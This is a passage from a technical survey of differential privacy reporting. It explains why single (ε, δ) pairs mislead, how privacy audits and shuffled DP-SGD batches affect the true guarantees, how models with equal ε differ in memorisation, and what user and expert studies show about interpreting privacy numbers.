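The argument also depends on both mechanisms being Gaussian, a condition Kulynych includes when stating the reversal in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*. Without that condition, the two (ε, δ) pairs do not determine which system protects people better. For example, the coin-flipping survey method, with coins weighted so that ε is 8 at δ = 0, also satisfies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, but it is far less private than the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6. An attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members could identify 99.97% of members under the survey method, compared with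 51% under the Gaussian mechanism.

### Mechanisms that have no overall order

Two Gaussian mechanisms can always be ranked by privacy using μ, but this may be impossible for mechanisms of different kinds. Terada and colleagues compare Laplace noise of scale 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation √2, each added to the same count. Both have a variance of 2, so the published counts are equally accurate by that measure. A publisher would report the Laplace version as ε = 1 with δ = 0, and the Gaussian version as ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

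The true positive rates of the best possible attacks do not fit that picture:

| False positive rate | Best attack on Laplace | Best attack on Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Laplace noise protects better than Gaussian noise against an attacker who accepts few false accusations, but worse against one who accepts many. The two trade-off curves cross at a false positive rate of about 11%, and because each curve is symmetric, they cross again at about 69%.

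The crossing comes from how often each kind of noise produces a large privacy loss. Suppose the true count is 101 with the target and 100 without. With Laplace noise, the published value is 101 or more half the time, and every such value has the maximum loss of exactly 1. With Gaussian noise, the loss averages 0.25 and exceeds 1 in only about 14% of runs, but it has no maximum. A cautious attacker waits for the rare outputs with a very large loss, which only Gaussian noise produces, while a less cautious one gains more from the frequent moderate losses under Laplace noise.

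No choice of a small δ fixes the comparison. Terada and colleagues tried five values of δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴, and at each one the converted pair made the Gaussian version look worse at every false positive rate in the table. Summarising both mechanisms by μ is misleading in the other direction. It makes the Laplace version look worse, because the smallest valid μ is 1.03 for the Laplace version and 0.71 for the Gaussian.

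A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s describes when one mechanism is more private than another without qualification. In the resulting ranking, called the *Blackwell order*, mechanism A is at least as private as mechanism B if A's trade-off curve is nowhere below B's. This is equivalent to saying that A's δ is no larger than B's at every ε, or that a random procedure can turn B's output into A's without using the data. Anyone who holds B's output could therefore carry out any attack on A by first simulating A's output, so B cannot be the safer of the two.

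Gaussian noise gives a simple example of the last condition. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to a count that already has Gaussian noise of variance 1 gives the same result as a count with noise of variance 2, so the noisier count is more private in the Blackwell order. No similar procedure turns the Laplace version above into the Gaussian version, or the reverse, because their curves cross.

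Privacy profiles can also cross when two systems use the same algorithm. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, describe such crossings as the norm for DP-SGD. Two of their example configurations share the pair ε = 4 and δ = 0.08 but have different profiles everywhere else. In another comparison, one configuration was slightly riskier in the worst case over all attackers, but consistently the better choice against an attacker who already strongly suspected that the record was, or was not, in the training data.

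Very long training runs reduce the problem because the total privacy loss over many small steps comes to resemble that of a Gaussian mechanism, and one of any two Gaussian mechanisms is always at least as private as the other at every delta. Kaissis and colleagues tested this on two configurations modelled on a large image-recognition project, with 1.4 million and 3.4 million steps. The remaining crossing changed an attacker's error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An analyst still needs the full privacy profile to tell whether a given run is long enough.

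### What a single pair implies about attacks

A single pair does put a limit on every attack. If α is the false positive rate, then

true positive rate ≤ min{1, e^ε α + δ, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α − δ)}

Gomez and colleagues apply this limit to a 40-layer image classifier that De and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2022, using 2,000 steps of DP-SGD, each on about a third of the images. The model reached 81.4% accuracy with a reported ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

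At a false positive rate of 10%, the term e^ε α + δ is 298, which sets no limit because it exceeds 1. The last term is 1 − 0.000335 × 0.89999, or 99.97%. (Gomez and colleagues print 99.95%, which fits an ε of about 7.5, the value that the model's μ of 1.57 implies at this δ.) Someone who knew only ε and δ would have to allow for an attack that finds nearly every member, while the full trade-off curve shows that an attack can find at most 61% of them.

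A limit of 61% is hardly reassuring, since an attacker guessing at random would catch only 10%. But it means the model leaks some information about its training pictures, not that it gives them almost no protection, as a limit of 99.97% would.

The same loss occurs at values of ε that most specialists consider fairly strict. Kulynych gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Judging from this pair alone, an attack with a false positive rate of 12% could catch 88% of members. But the mechanism has a μ of 0.5, so the best attack at that false positive rate catches 25%.

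The following pairs of epsilon and delta come from one profile and all hold for the clinic's count with μ = 1, but each implies its own limit on attacks with a false positive rate of 1%.

| ε | δ | Limit on the true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 15% |
| 1.83 | 0.03 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 20% |
| 4.4 | 10⁻⁵ | 80% |
| 5.8 | 10⁻⁸ | 99.7% |

All the limits apply at once, so the lowest one, 9.2%, is the effective limit, and the best attack achieves exactly that. The (ε, δ) pair that gives this limit has a δ of 0.03, which no clinic would publish because, taken alone, it would permit a 3% chance of exposing a patient with certainty. For the image classifier, the pair that gives the 61% limit has an ε of about 0.8 and a δ of about 0.4.

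A small δ is useful for showing that catastrophic privacy failures are rare, but it makes the (ε, δ) pair a poor guide to ordinary attacks. Each pair gives two straight lines that touch the real trade-off curve from below, and the curve is the upper edge of the lines from all pairs. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* points out that keeping only the lines with small δ discards information about the rest of the curve.

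For the clinic's count, the conventional pair of ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives the exact limit on an attacker's success only at a false positive rate of about one in two million, where the best attack correctly identifies about five in every 100,000 members. This is useful to a hospital worried about an extremely cautious attacker, but most evaluations consider attackers with far higher false positive rates.

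For the same noise, the (ε, δ) pair at a smaller δ gives a looser bound on ordinary attacks. In Terada and colleagues' example of a count with Gaussian noise of variance 2, the pair at δ = 10⁻⁶ limits the true positive rate to 27% at a false positive rate of 1%. The limit rises to 89% at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 99.6% at δ = 10⁻¹⁴, while the best attack achieves a true positive rate of 5.3% regardless of δ.

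### Regret as a measure of what the pair loses

*Regret*, a measure that Kaissis and colleagues introduced for comparing mechanisms, puts a number on this loss. It starts from an attacker who has some prior belief about whether a record is in the data and who wants to be wrong as rarely as possible. The attacker's error rate is

P(record out) × false positive rate + P(record in) × miss rate

For each prior belief, some attack minimizes this error. Gomez and colleagues calculate the minimum error twice, once from the mechanism's real trade-off curve and once from the curve that the published guarantee implies. The regret of the published guarantee is the largest difference between the two minimums over all prior beliefs.

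For the image classifier, the actual privacy curve guarantees that an attacker who starts at even odds is wrong at least 22% of the time, while the (ε, δ) pair guarantees only 0.03%. Gomez and colleagues put the regret of reporting the pair at 21.7%.

A reader with no guarantee would have to assume that the attacker is never wrong, and would underestimate the attacker's error by only 0.03 percentage points more than a reader who relies on the published ε of 8. For attackers at even odds, then, the published ε gives readers almost no information, although the training protected the pictures considerably.

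The loss is much smaller for Laplace noise. Gomez and colleagues find that reporting ε = 1 for Laplace noise of scale 1 has a regret of 3.4%. The image classifier's larger loss therefore comes from summarizing a Gaussian-like curve with one (ε, δ) pair at a tiny δ, and a single ε can be a reasonable summary of a different kind of mechanism.

Comparing two mechanisms directly by regret also shows that matching both ε and δ does not guarantee equal protection. Kaissis and colleagues began with a DP-SGD configuration that used 1% of the data in each of 500 steps. They then raised the share of data per step to between 4% and 90% and the number of steps to as many as 1,500, and adjusted the noise so that every configuration had ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker's smallest error fell by up to 12 percentage points from the starting configuration, which means weaker protection. The largest drops came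 with large batches and many steps, which practitioners favour for accuracy.

Regret also has a weakness. It is measured in absolute percentage points, so it gives little weight to attacks that identify few members but do so with high confidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack identifies 1.8% of members when a count has Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and 0.27% when it has Laplace noise of scale 1. The Gaussian noise exposes about seven times as many members, but the difference is only 1.6 percentage points. Many researchers therefore prefer to compare attacks at one low false positive rate. Kaissis and colleagues object that nobody has agreed on which rate to use, so an author can pick the one that gives the most impressive result. Both objections are fair, and both are reasons to look at the whole curve when it is available.

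### Two errors in opposite directions

The same system can have a smaller ε at a larger δ, so a loosely chosen δ makes it look more private and distorts comparisons with other systems. It also weakens compliance rules. If an official caps ε without fixing δ, a clinic can meet the cap by reporting ε at a larger δ, without changing its system.

Treating epsilon and delta as a full account of the risk makes most systems based on Gaussian noise look riskier than they are. This error affects judgements about a single system, as when an official rejects the image classifier because e^8 is 2,981 and so overestimates what attackers can do to it.

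One report can cause both errors, and they do not cancel out. The clinic's epsilon of 4.4 makes its privacy protection look stronger than that of another clinic reporting 5.8 for the same noise, and it also makes ordinary attacks look far more dangerous than they are.

Leaky randomised response, the survey method that sometimes releases a true answer outright, reaches the limit implied by its pair at every false positive rate, so a reader cannot assume that every pair is too pessimistic. A reader who knows that the noise is Gaussian can recover μ from the pair and work out the real limits. Without that knowledge, the reader can safely rely only on the limit the pair implies.

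## What attack experiments show about models with the same reported pair

A reported ε is an upper bound on privacy loss, calculated from the noise, the sampling and the number of training steps. *Privacy auditing* provides a lower bound. An auditor attacks the mechanism, measures how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with that success rate. If this lower bound is close to the reported ε, the true value can't be much smaller than reported, but if it is higher, the guarantee is false.

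### From attack results to a lower bound

The auditor picks a target record, called a canary, which is often an odd one such as a mislabelled picture. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh noise each time. To run the attack, the auditor scores each model, for example by how well it fits the canary, and guesses that the canary was in the training data when the score passes a threshold.

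Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind and sets δ to 10⁻⁵. The attack flags 5 of the models without the canary and 400 of the models with it. The observed rates are 0.5% and 40%, but the attack may have been lucky. The auditor therefore uses the least impressive rates that fit the counts at 95% confidence, which are a false positive rate of 1.16% and a true positive rate of 36.95%. Since the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ,

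ε ≥ ln((0.3695 − 0.00001) / 0.0116) ≈ 3.5

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give this formula but prefer to calculate a lower bound on μ and then convert it to ε. With the same counts, their preferred method gives a μ of at least 1.94, which corresponds to an ε of about 9.6. The results differ so much because, when δ is tiny, success at an ordinary false positive rate is weak evidence about ε. Calculating ε from μ is valid only if the trade-off curve is close to Gaussian, as it usually is for DP-SGD.

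The number of models limits what an audit can prove. By the direct formula, an attack that made no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. Proving that ε is at least 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

An audit of this size also cannot check δ, which auditors usually fix in advance. If a training procedure exposed the canary outright in one run out of 100,000, an auditor with 1,000 models would have a 1% chance of seeing it. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures are rarer than 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

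### How close attacks come to the reported epsilon

Early audits of DP-SGD produced lower bounds far below the reported ε. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues credit Nasr and colleagues (2021) with the first tight audit. That audit used many training runs and a powerful attacker who chose a pathological dataset, saw every update and inserted a gradient at each step. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr and colleagues obtained tight estimates on standard datasets with far fewer runs by comparing the attack with the whole trade-off curve.

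Dorseuil and colleagues re-ran several well-known audits. The table gives the best lower bound from a statistically valid method for each audit, averaged over 16 repetitions.

| What the attacker does and sees | Model and data | Reported ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants one picture, sees the final model | Two-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 1.1 |
| Plants a gradient at each step, sees every update | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.4 |
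| Plants 5,000 canaries in one training run, sees inside the training | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 3.1, or 4.4 through μ |
| Chooses the starting parameters, sees the final model | Last layer of a network, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.1 |

The attacker in the first row is the most realistic, and the lower bound on ε from that attack is only a small part of the reported value. This does not show that hiding the intermediate updates makes a model safe. The attacker in the last row also sees only the final model, but worst-case starting parameters bring the lower bound to within a fifth of the reported value.

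The second row is the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues, whose own method gives a higher figure, 6.8. They tried many thresholds on one set of scores and reported the best result, as many other auditors have done. The best of many noisy results is partly luck, so the stated confidence no longer holds. When Dorseuil and colleagues simulated this practice on Gaussian noise of known strength, up to 19.4% of the lower bounds exceeded the true value, although the stated error rate was 5%.

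Valid methods lowered the published bounds that had this flaw by 5% to 93%. The largest drop was in the 2023 audit at a reported ε of 1, where the lower bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Some of the reduction occurs because the valid methods are conservative, so the true figures may lie between the published and corrected bounds.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) nevertheless reports that, across the field, audits get within 30% of the reported ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. After correction, the 2023 audit gets that close only at its largest ε, 16, though the audit in the last row of the table is well within 30%. Gomez and colleagues add that modern accounting almost matches the results of audits in which the attacker may choose the entire dataset. The reported ε is therefore close to the privacy loss that the strongest attackers can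 demonstrate, even where it greatly overstates the loss to weaker ones.

Newer audits try to get the same information from a single training run, because training thousands of large models is too expensive. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical ε and obtains tighter bounds from 100 canaries than competing methods do from nearly 2,500. It also detects faulty implementations that earlier audits missed. One error it tested was noise scaled for half the clipping length used in training.

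Audits of language models can be much looser. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an audit of a billion-parameter language model trained at an ε of 5 recovered an ε of only 0.09. Either the model leaked very little or the attack was weak, and the result alone doesn't show which.

A lower bound above the reported ε is much more informative. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the open-source code for a new training method that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. They showed with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy its claimed guarantee.

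### When training picks its batches differently from the analysis

A much more common error in reporting DP-SGD is to compute ε for a different way of picking batches than the one used in training. The standard analysis assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which each example joins each batch independently with a fixed probability, so batch sizes vary. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, which is faster on large datasets and suits hardware that expects fixed-size batches. Nobody has a tight formula for the privacy of shuffling, so developers who shuffle often report the ε for Poisson sampling. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* already did this in 2016, and acknowledged it.

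*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows that ε can be much larger with shuffling than with Poisson sampling. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with a noise level of 0.5 and δ at 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives one above 10.99. The limit on how much an attacker's odds can change rises from a factor of about 7 to about 59,000, so reporting the Poisson figure for a shuffled run makes the protection look far stronger than it is. If the data were not shuffled at all, ε would be 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this case.

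The gap arises because, when batches are the same size, an attacker can use the other records to find the target's batch. Suppose batches hold 100 records and every record except the target contributes −1 to its batch's sum. Before noise, every batch without the target sums to −100. The target's batch has only 99 other records, so it sums to −98 if the target contributes 1 and −99 if the target is blanked out. The attacker can look for the batch that stands out and concentrate on it. Under Poisson sampling, the other records join batches independently of the target, so they don't help the attacker find it.

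Annamalai and colleagues tested how much this matters at the settings practitioners use. They audited a simplified version of DP-SGD with shuffling at 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length, taken from two published projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In two thirds of the settings, they found a substantial gap between the reported ε and the measured lower bound. For a language model trained on pairs of sentences, the reported ε was 3.00 and the lower bound was 12.73. The figures were 7.53 and 13.54 for one image classifier, and 6.24 and 6.39 for another.

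These audits also tried many thresholds and reported the best result without correcting for that choice, so some of the lower bounds may be slightly too high. That cannot explain a fourfold gap measured over ten million runs, especially since Chua and colleagues derived their gap mathematically. A fairer objection is that the attacker in these tests controls the gradient of every record, which would ruin a real model. With weaker attackers, the result depended on how many gradients they could insert.

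A small image classifier was trained with batches of 100 and a reported ε of 1. An attacker who planted one gradient in every batch proved that ε was at least 3.46. An attacker who planted only the target's gradient proved a lower bound below 1, so an auditor who tried only that attack would have wrongly concluded that the model met its guarantee. With batches of 1,000 instead of 100, the stronger attacker proved a lower bound of only 0.96.

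Careless shuffling widens the gap between the reported and measured ε. Some code shuffles only within a small part of the dataset, and some forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. At a reported ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.29 for an example of partial shuffling and 1.00 for batch shuffling.

Developers can close the gap by using the Poisson sampling that the analysis assumes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that the gap persists over several passes through the data. They also developed a way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets using massively parallel computation. But shuffling remains common, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) focuses on it because it matches practical implementations.

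*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes another mismatch. Many implementations divide the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size, a step the usual analysis leaves out. If the divisor depends on the number of records, one extra record changes the scale of the noise in every coordinate of the output. The change in each coordinate is tiny, but an attacker can measure it across a great many coordinates.

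Wang and colleagues found leakage above the claimed level in four implementations, but they could test only small datasets because tight audits are resource-intensive. Dividing by a fixed public number avoids the problem, because rescaling the output then uses no private data.

### The same pair with different memorisation

Even when the accounting is right, models with the same ε and δ can differ widely in how much of their training data they repeat. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on about 33,500 emails from the energy company Enron, and Llama-2 models on invented profiles of authors. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. For each combination, they calculated the noise needed to reach the same ε and δ. They kept only models that achieved at least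 90% of the best model's improvement, so that no model scored well on privacy just because it had learned nothing.

For the emails, the main measure of memorisation was the length of a secret, such as a block of phone numbers, divided by the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce it. For the profiles, the measure was the share of authors whose genre the model named in at least one of ten answers. At an ε of 8, some Llama-2 models revealed the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed very few.

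Chance explains only part of this spread. For the smaller GPT-2 model at an ε of 8, the standard deviation of the memorisation score was 0.41 across training settings and 0.19 across repeated runs with the same settings. The spread grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

The learning rate had the strongest effect, yet it does not enter the usual calculation of ε. That calculation assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient, and the learning rate only determines how training uses those gradients afterwards. Two models can therefore both have an ε of 8 even if one learned much more from the gradients than the other.

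None of this shows that the guarantee failed, because ε is only an upper limit. The guarantee also applied to each email separately, but one of the secrets, a signature with phone numbers, appeared in 925 emails. A guarantee converted to cover all 925 would set no useful limit. A reader who assumed that an ε of 8 protected the owner of those phone numbers would think the owner was much safer than they were.

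Hu and colleagues accept this mismatch and argue that it matters less in a study that compares models. They also shuffled their batches but reported the ε for Poisson sampling, so the true ε may have been higher than stated.

An average memorisation score can hide a badly exposed individual. If a model revealed the genre of one author out of 52 and nothing about the rest, its average score would be only 2%. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the email analysis using the most memorised secret instead of the average, and the differences between settings remained. But the worst of 13 selected secrets is still far from the worst case in differential privacy, which covers every possible record and dataset.

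Audits did not predict which models memorised more. Among GPT-2 models with a reported ε of 8, the rank correlation between the audited ε and the memorisation score was −0.13, close to zero. Raising the learning rate to its highest setting increased memorisation but lowered the audited ε. The audit relied on how well a model fitted its canaries, and the results followed the model's general quality much more closely than its memorisation of secrets. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a stronger audit would find a relationship.

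The spread makes it hard to set a safe limit on ε by testing models. An official might test one model at an ε of 8, find little memorisation, and approve every model with an ε of 8 or less. A developer could then meet the limit with different training settings and release a model that memorises far more. Developers have a reason to choose such settings, because the usual ways to improve accuracy at a fixed ε, including higher learning rates, also increased memorisation in the experiments.

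## How lay readers and specialists interpret the numbers

Most people never see the ε of the differentially private system that protects their data. Companies and agencies tend to report that number only in technical documents and give the public a sentence or two of description. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, gathered 76 such descriptions from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and tested what they lead people to expect.

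### Descriptions without numbers

The 76 descriptions fell into six themes, and Cummings and colleagues tested one short description for each theme. One called differential privacy the gold standard, another mentioned that Apple and Uber use it, and a third said that individuals "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". None gave a value for ε or δ.

In the survey, 1,208 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers imagined being asked to share either their salary with a pay-transparency initiative or their medical records with a research charity. Six groups each read one of the descriptions, and a seventh read none. Everyone then judged whether their data could reach hackers, police with a court order, the organisation collecting it, a data analyst, other organisations, or readers of the published charts.

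The right answers depend on where the system adds noise. In the *local model*, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody else holds the true data. In the *central model*, an organisation stores the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. Someone who hacks a typical central system gets the true records, however small ε is.

The description that promised almost no risk changed expectations the most. Compared with people who read no description, its readers had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not learn their data, and 1.9 times the odds of believing this about the police. They also expected more protection from analysts, other organisations and published charts. In a typical central system, only the belief about charts is correct, so the description greatly overstated the protection.

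Cummings and colleagues compared six descriptions on six risks without correcting for the number of comparisons. About two of the 36 comparisons would look significant by chance, but 18 did, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall effect. Respondents judged only about half of the risks correctly for the central model, and fewer than half for the local model.

In a separate survey of 1,216 workers, 60% wanted to know more, before sharing their data, about the risk of it reaching other organisations, and 52% about the risk from hackers. Only 41% asked about exposure through published charts, the one risk of the three that ε limits in a typical central system. People who worried about hackers had three times the odds of sharing their data when the researchers told them this risk was absent rather than high. A lower risk of exposure through charts made no clear difference to whether people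 shared, even among those who had asked about it.

None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest this may be because the descriptions often raised expectations about risks that their readers did not care about.

### Epsilon as odds

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that change with ε. They asked 963 US adults to imagine an employee who wants to answer "no" when asked whether their manager supports them adequately. The manager will see a noisy count of the "no" answers and may retaliate. The numbers in the explanations are calculated for the worst case, in which the manager knows that everyone else will answer "yes" and thinks the employee is equally likely to answer either way.

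Some respondents read the odds that the manager would believe they had answered "no" if they had answered "no" and if they had not. Others saw the same odds with a grid of 100 icons. A third group instead saw sample reports, with five counts that the manager might receive if they answered "no" and five if they did not. The researchers set ε to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4, but respondents never saw ε itself or the term "differential privacy".

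The odds are for a true count of 0 or 1 with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε added. The manager's best guess is "no" if the published count is above one half. If the employee answered "no", the manager guesses wrong only when the noise is below −½. The probability of this is ½ × e^(−ε/2), which is 18% at ε = 2.

| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if the employee did not say so | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if the employee did | Highest probability the manager can reach from 50% |
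|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98% |

The last column, which respondents did not see, shows the upper limit that pure differential privacy places on the manager's confidence. The odds show how often the manager would lean the right way, but not how strongly. At ε = 0.1, respondents read that 52 of 100 reports would lead the manager to "believe" that the employee answered "no". But no report could make the manager more than 52.5% sure, so an employee who took "believe" literally would think the protection much weaker than it is. The comparison figure of 48 helps correct that impression.

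To measure comprehension, Nanayakkara and colleagues asked whether a manager would be more likely to suspect that an employee had answered "no" if the employee had done so, and whether the manager would be more than twice as likely. Compared with respondents who saw sample reports, those who read the chances in text had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who saw them as icons had 7.6 times the odds. The sample reports showed five random counts, which give a poor sense of a probability, and several respondents who saw them wanted to know the chances instead.

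These questions test whether people can compare two numbers in front of them, not whether they could interpret an ε of 2 on its own. Respondents who saw the odds felt they understood no better than those who read a general description of differential privacy without odds. They did feel better informed for their decision, but no more confident in making it.

People were less willing to share their honest answer when the protection was weaker. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by about 0.81, which more than halves the odds over the tested range of 0.1 to 4. The people who saw sample reports understood the risk least but were the most willing to share, so willingness to share is a bad measure of whether an explanation works.

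Nanayakkara and colleagues tested only Laplace noise, with δ at zero. They note that the same method works for Gaussian noise if the calculation uses the normal distribution. For the clinic's count with noise of standard deviation 1, the calculation gives 69 reports out of 100 if the patient has the diagnosis and 31 if not. The clinic could report an ε of 4.4 or 5.8 for this noise, depending on δ, but the odds would be the same.

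Someone who calculated the odds from the published ε would get a different answer. Assuming Laplace noise with ε = 4.4 gives 94 out of 100, and assuming the worst mechanism that ε and δ allow gives 99. Odds are easier to understand than ε, but a publisher has to calculate them from the actual noise, because odds based on ε and δ alone would make the clinic's protection look much weaker than it is.

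### Percentages, frequencies and numeracy

Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, borrowed formats from medical research on how to tell patients about risks. In their scenario, a ride-sharing app passes users' location data to a local authority. The 343 participants, all US workers on Mechanical Turk, each saw one of seven notices. Six gave the risk as a percentage or as a frequency, such as 26 out of 50. Some of these added the risk before any sharing, and others added the chance that nothing would happen. The seventh described the protection only in words.

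All six numerical notices used ε = 0.1, which Franzen and colleagues converted into a risk with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). The result, about 52%, is the highest confidence an attacker who starts at 50% can reach. The notices stated that at most 52% of statistics would reveal whether a person had visited a location.

A literal reading is alarming and wrong. The data would raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to at most 52.5%, which is still close to guessing. Readers could tell this only from the notices that also gave the initial 50%.

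Participants then judged four statements about differential privacy as true or false. They got 1.74 right on average, fewer than the 2 expected from guessing. With 343 people, guessing would almost never produce an average that low, so many participants probably held mistaken beliefs. The averages for the seven notices ranged from 1.58 to 1.98, and the differences were not statistically significant. The highest and lowest averages both came from notices that gave the initial 50%, one as a frequency and the other as a percentage.

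People who read the notice without numbers rated their understanding highest, at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 to 5.1 for the numerical notices, but they answered the questions no better. Franzen and colleagues call this overconfidence. Confidence was significantly lower for only one numerical notice, the one that gave a frequency with the initial risk, and its readers also scored highest on the questions.

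The four questions covered general points, such as whether some risk exists even without sharing data, but not how strong the protection was. The study therefore can't show whether people who read "52%" understood the level of protection better than people who read no number, and Franzen and colleagues leave that to later research. *What Are the Chances?* and *We Need a Standard* both later cite the study as evidence that numerical formats can help comprehension, though it found no significant improvement.

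The evidence on numeracy is also mixed. Franzen and colleagues report that people with low scores on a statistics test tended to be overconfident, but this was significant for only one notice, and they tested many combinations. Nanayakkara and colleagues found a clearer effect on comprehension, where more numerate respondents had 2.2 times the odds of a higher score. Explanations with numbers may therefore work best for more numerate readers, who need them least.

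### People who set the parameters

Employees and app users only decide whether to share their data, and the people who choose ε often have no training in differential privacy. Nanayakkara and colleagues list several tools that show these people how their choice of ε affects accuracy or risk.

Laud and Pankova (2019) argue in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* that nobody can say in advance how small ε must be to be safe, because that depends on the query, the data and how one measures the difference between two datasets. They propose translating ε into an attacker's advantage in guessing a particular fact about someone.

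*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows how a data owner could start from an acceptable risk and work back to ε. In its example, a government agency publishes monthly statistics about a restricted database. The agency wants to be 99% sure that, over a year, no attacker's estimate of the chance that a given person has access to the database will rise by more than 20 percentage points.

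This limit corresponds to a total ε of 0.81. With a total δ of 10⁻⁶, the agency can use an ε of about 0.135 each month. If it insisted on δ = 0 and added up the monthly values, it could use only 0.068. Accepting a small δ therefore roughly doubles the monthly ε, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because with δ = 0 the limit holds with certainty instead of 99% probability.

The choice of risk measure also changes how serious an ε looks. Kazan and colleagues consider a company that reports ε = 1.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With 95% probability, an attacker whose initial estimate is 50% can raise it to at most 86%, and one whose initial estimate is 10% can raise it to at most 40%. The first rise is larger in percentage points (36 against 30), but the second is larger as a multiple of the initial estimate (4 against 1.7). An official could reasonably consider either case worse, and ε alone doesn't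 determine which measure to use.

Kazan and colleagues also consider a service that publishes statistics every day, each day's release satisfying zCDP with ρ = 0.01. By their bound, an attacker who starts at 50% could reach 83% after a week and 96% after a month. An official who looked only at the small daily figure would think the data much safer than these bounds suggest. The bounds are pessimistic, though, because they rely on converting zCDP to ε and δ. If the noise is Gaussian, a direct calculation gives about 72% after a week.

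### What twelve specialists thought mattered

*We Need a Standard* draws on interviews conducted between May and August 2024 with 12 specialists from 10 organisations. They averaged 7.5 years of experience with differential privacy. Five had played key roles in US government systems and six in industry. The interviewers let them bring up whatever they thought important, so a low count for a topic may only mean that it did not come up.

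Many of them thought that discussions overemphasized ε. One said that "everything besides epsilon is overlooked", and another that debates about differential privacy had become only about ε, shutting out other issues. Even so, eight called ε a key parameter, and five valued it as a way to interpret and compare systems. One of those five also warned that people would compare the numbers because doing so is easy, and might draw wrong conclusions.

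Seven experts said that people often overlook the privacy unit. One suspected that some companies claim to protect each user when they only protect each device. If someone has a phone, a tablet and a laptop, a pure guarantee of ε = 2 for each device becomes ε = 6 for the person. For an attacker who starts at 50% confidence, the maximum confidence after seeing the output rises from 88% to 99.8%. A reader who missed the distinction would greatly overestimate that person's protection.

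Specialists have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a guarantee. *We Need a Standard* describes a published data release whose confusing statement of the privacy unit led other researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than the publishers claimed. The publishers had to clarify the statement in print.

The ε values the experts considered normal ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five experts described 4 or less as common or ideal. One divided the scale into high privacy below 1, medium privacy from 1 to 10, and "basically no privacy" above 10. Another thought anything above 1 or 2 was too much for simple data, but would accept up to 20 for data with many attributes.

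At an ε of 4, the imaginary manager suspects the right answer in 93 of 100 reports. Lay readers who saw those odds might be surprised that experts call this ε ideal. Both views can be reasonable, because the manager sees a single count with Laplace noise, while a published ε often covers many releases and Gaussian noise, which ordinary attacks exploit much less. But the experts' ranges come without a unit, a δ or a type of noise, so nobody can use them to judge a particular system.

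The experts agreed only that δ should be very small. One suggested 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, another 1/√n, and a third 1/(n log n). For a million people, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/(n log n), with the natural logarithm, is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly 14,000 times smaller. A procedure that publishes each record with probability δ would expose about 1,000 people on average at δ = 0.001, and most likely nobody at δ = 7 × 10⁻⁸.

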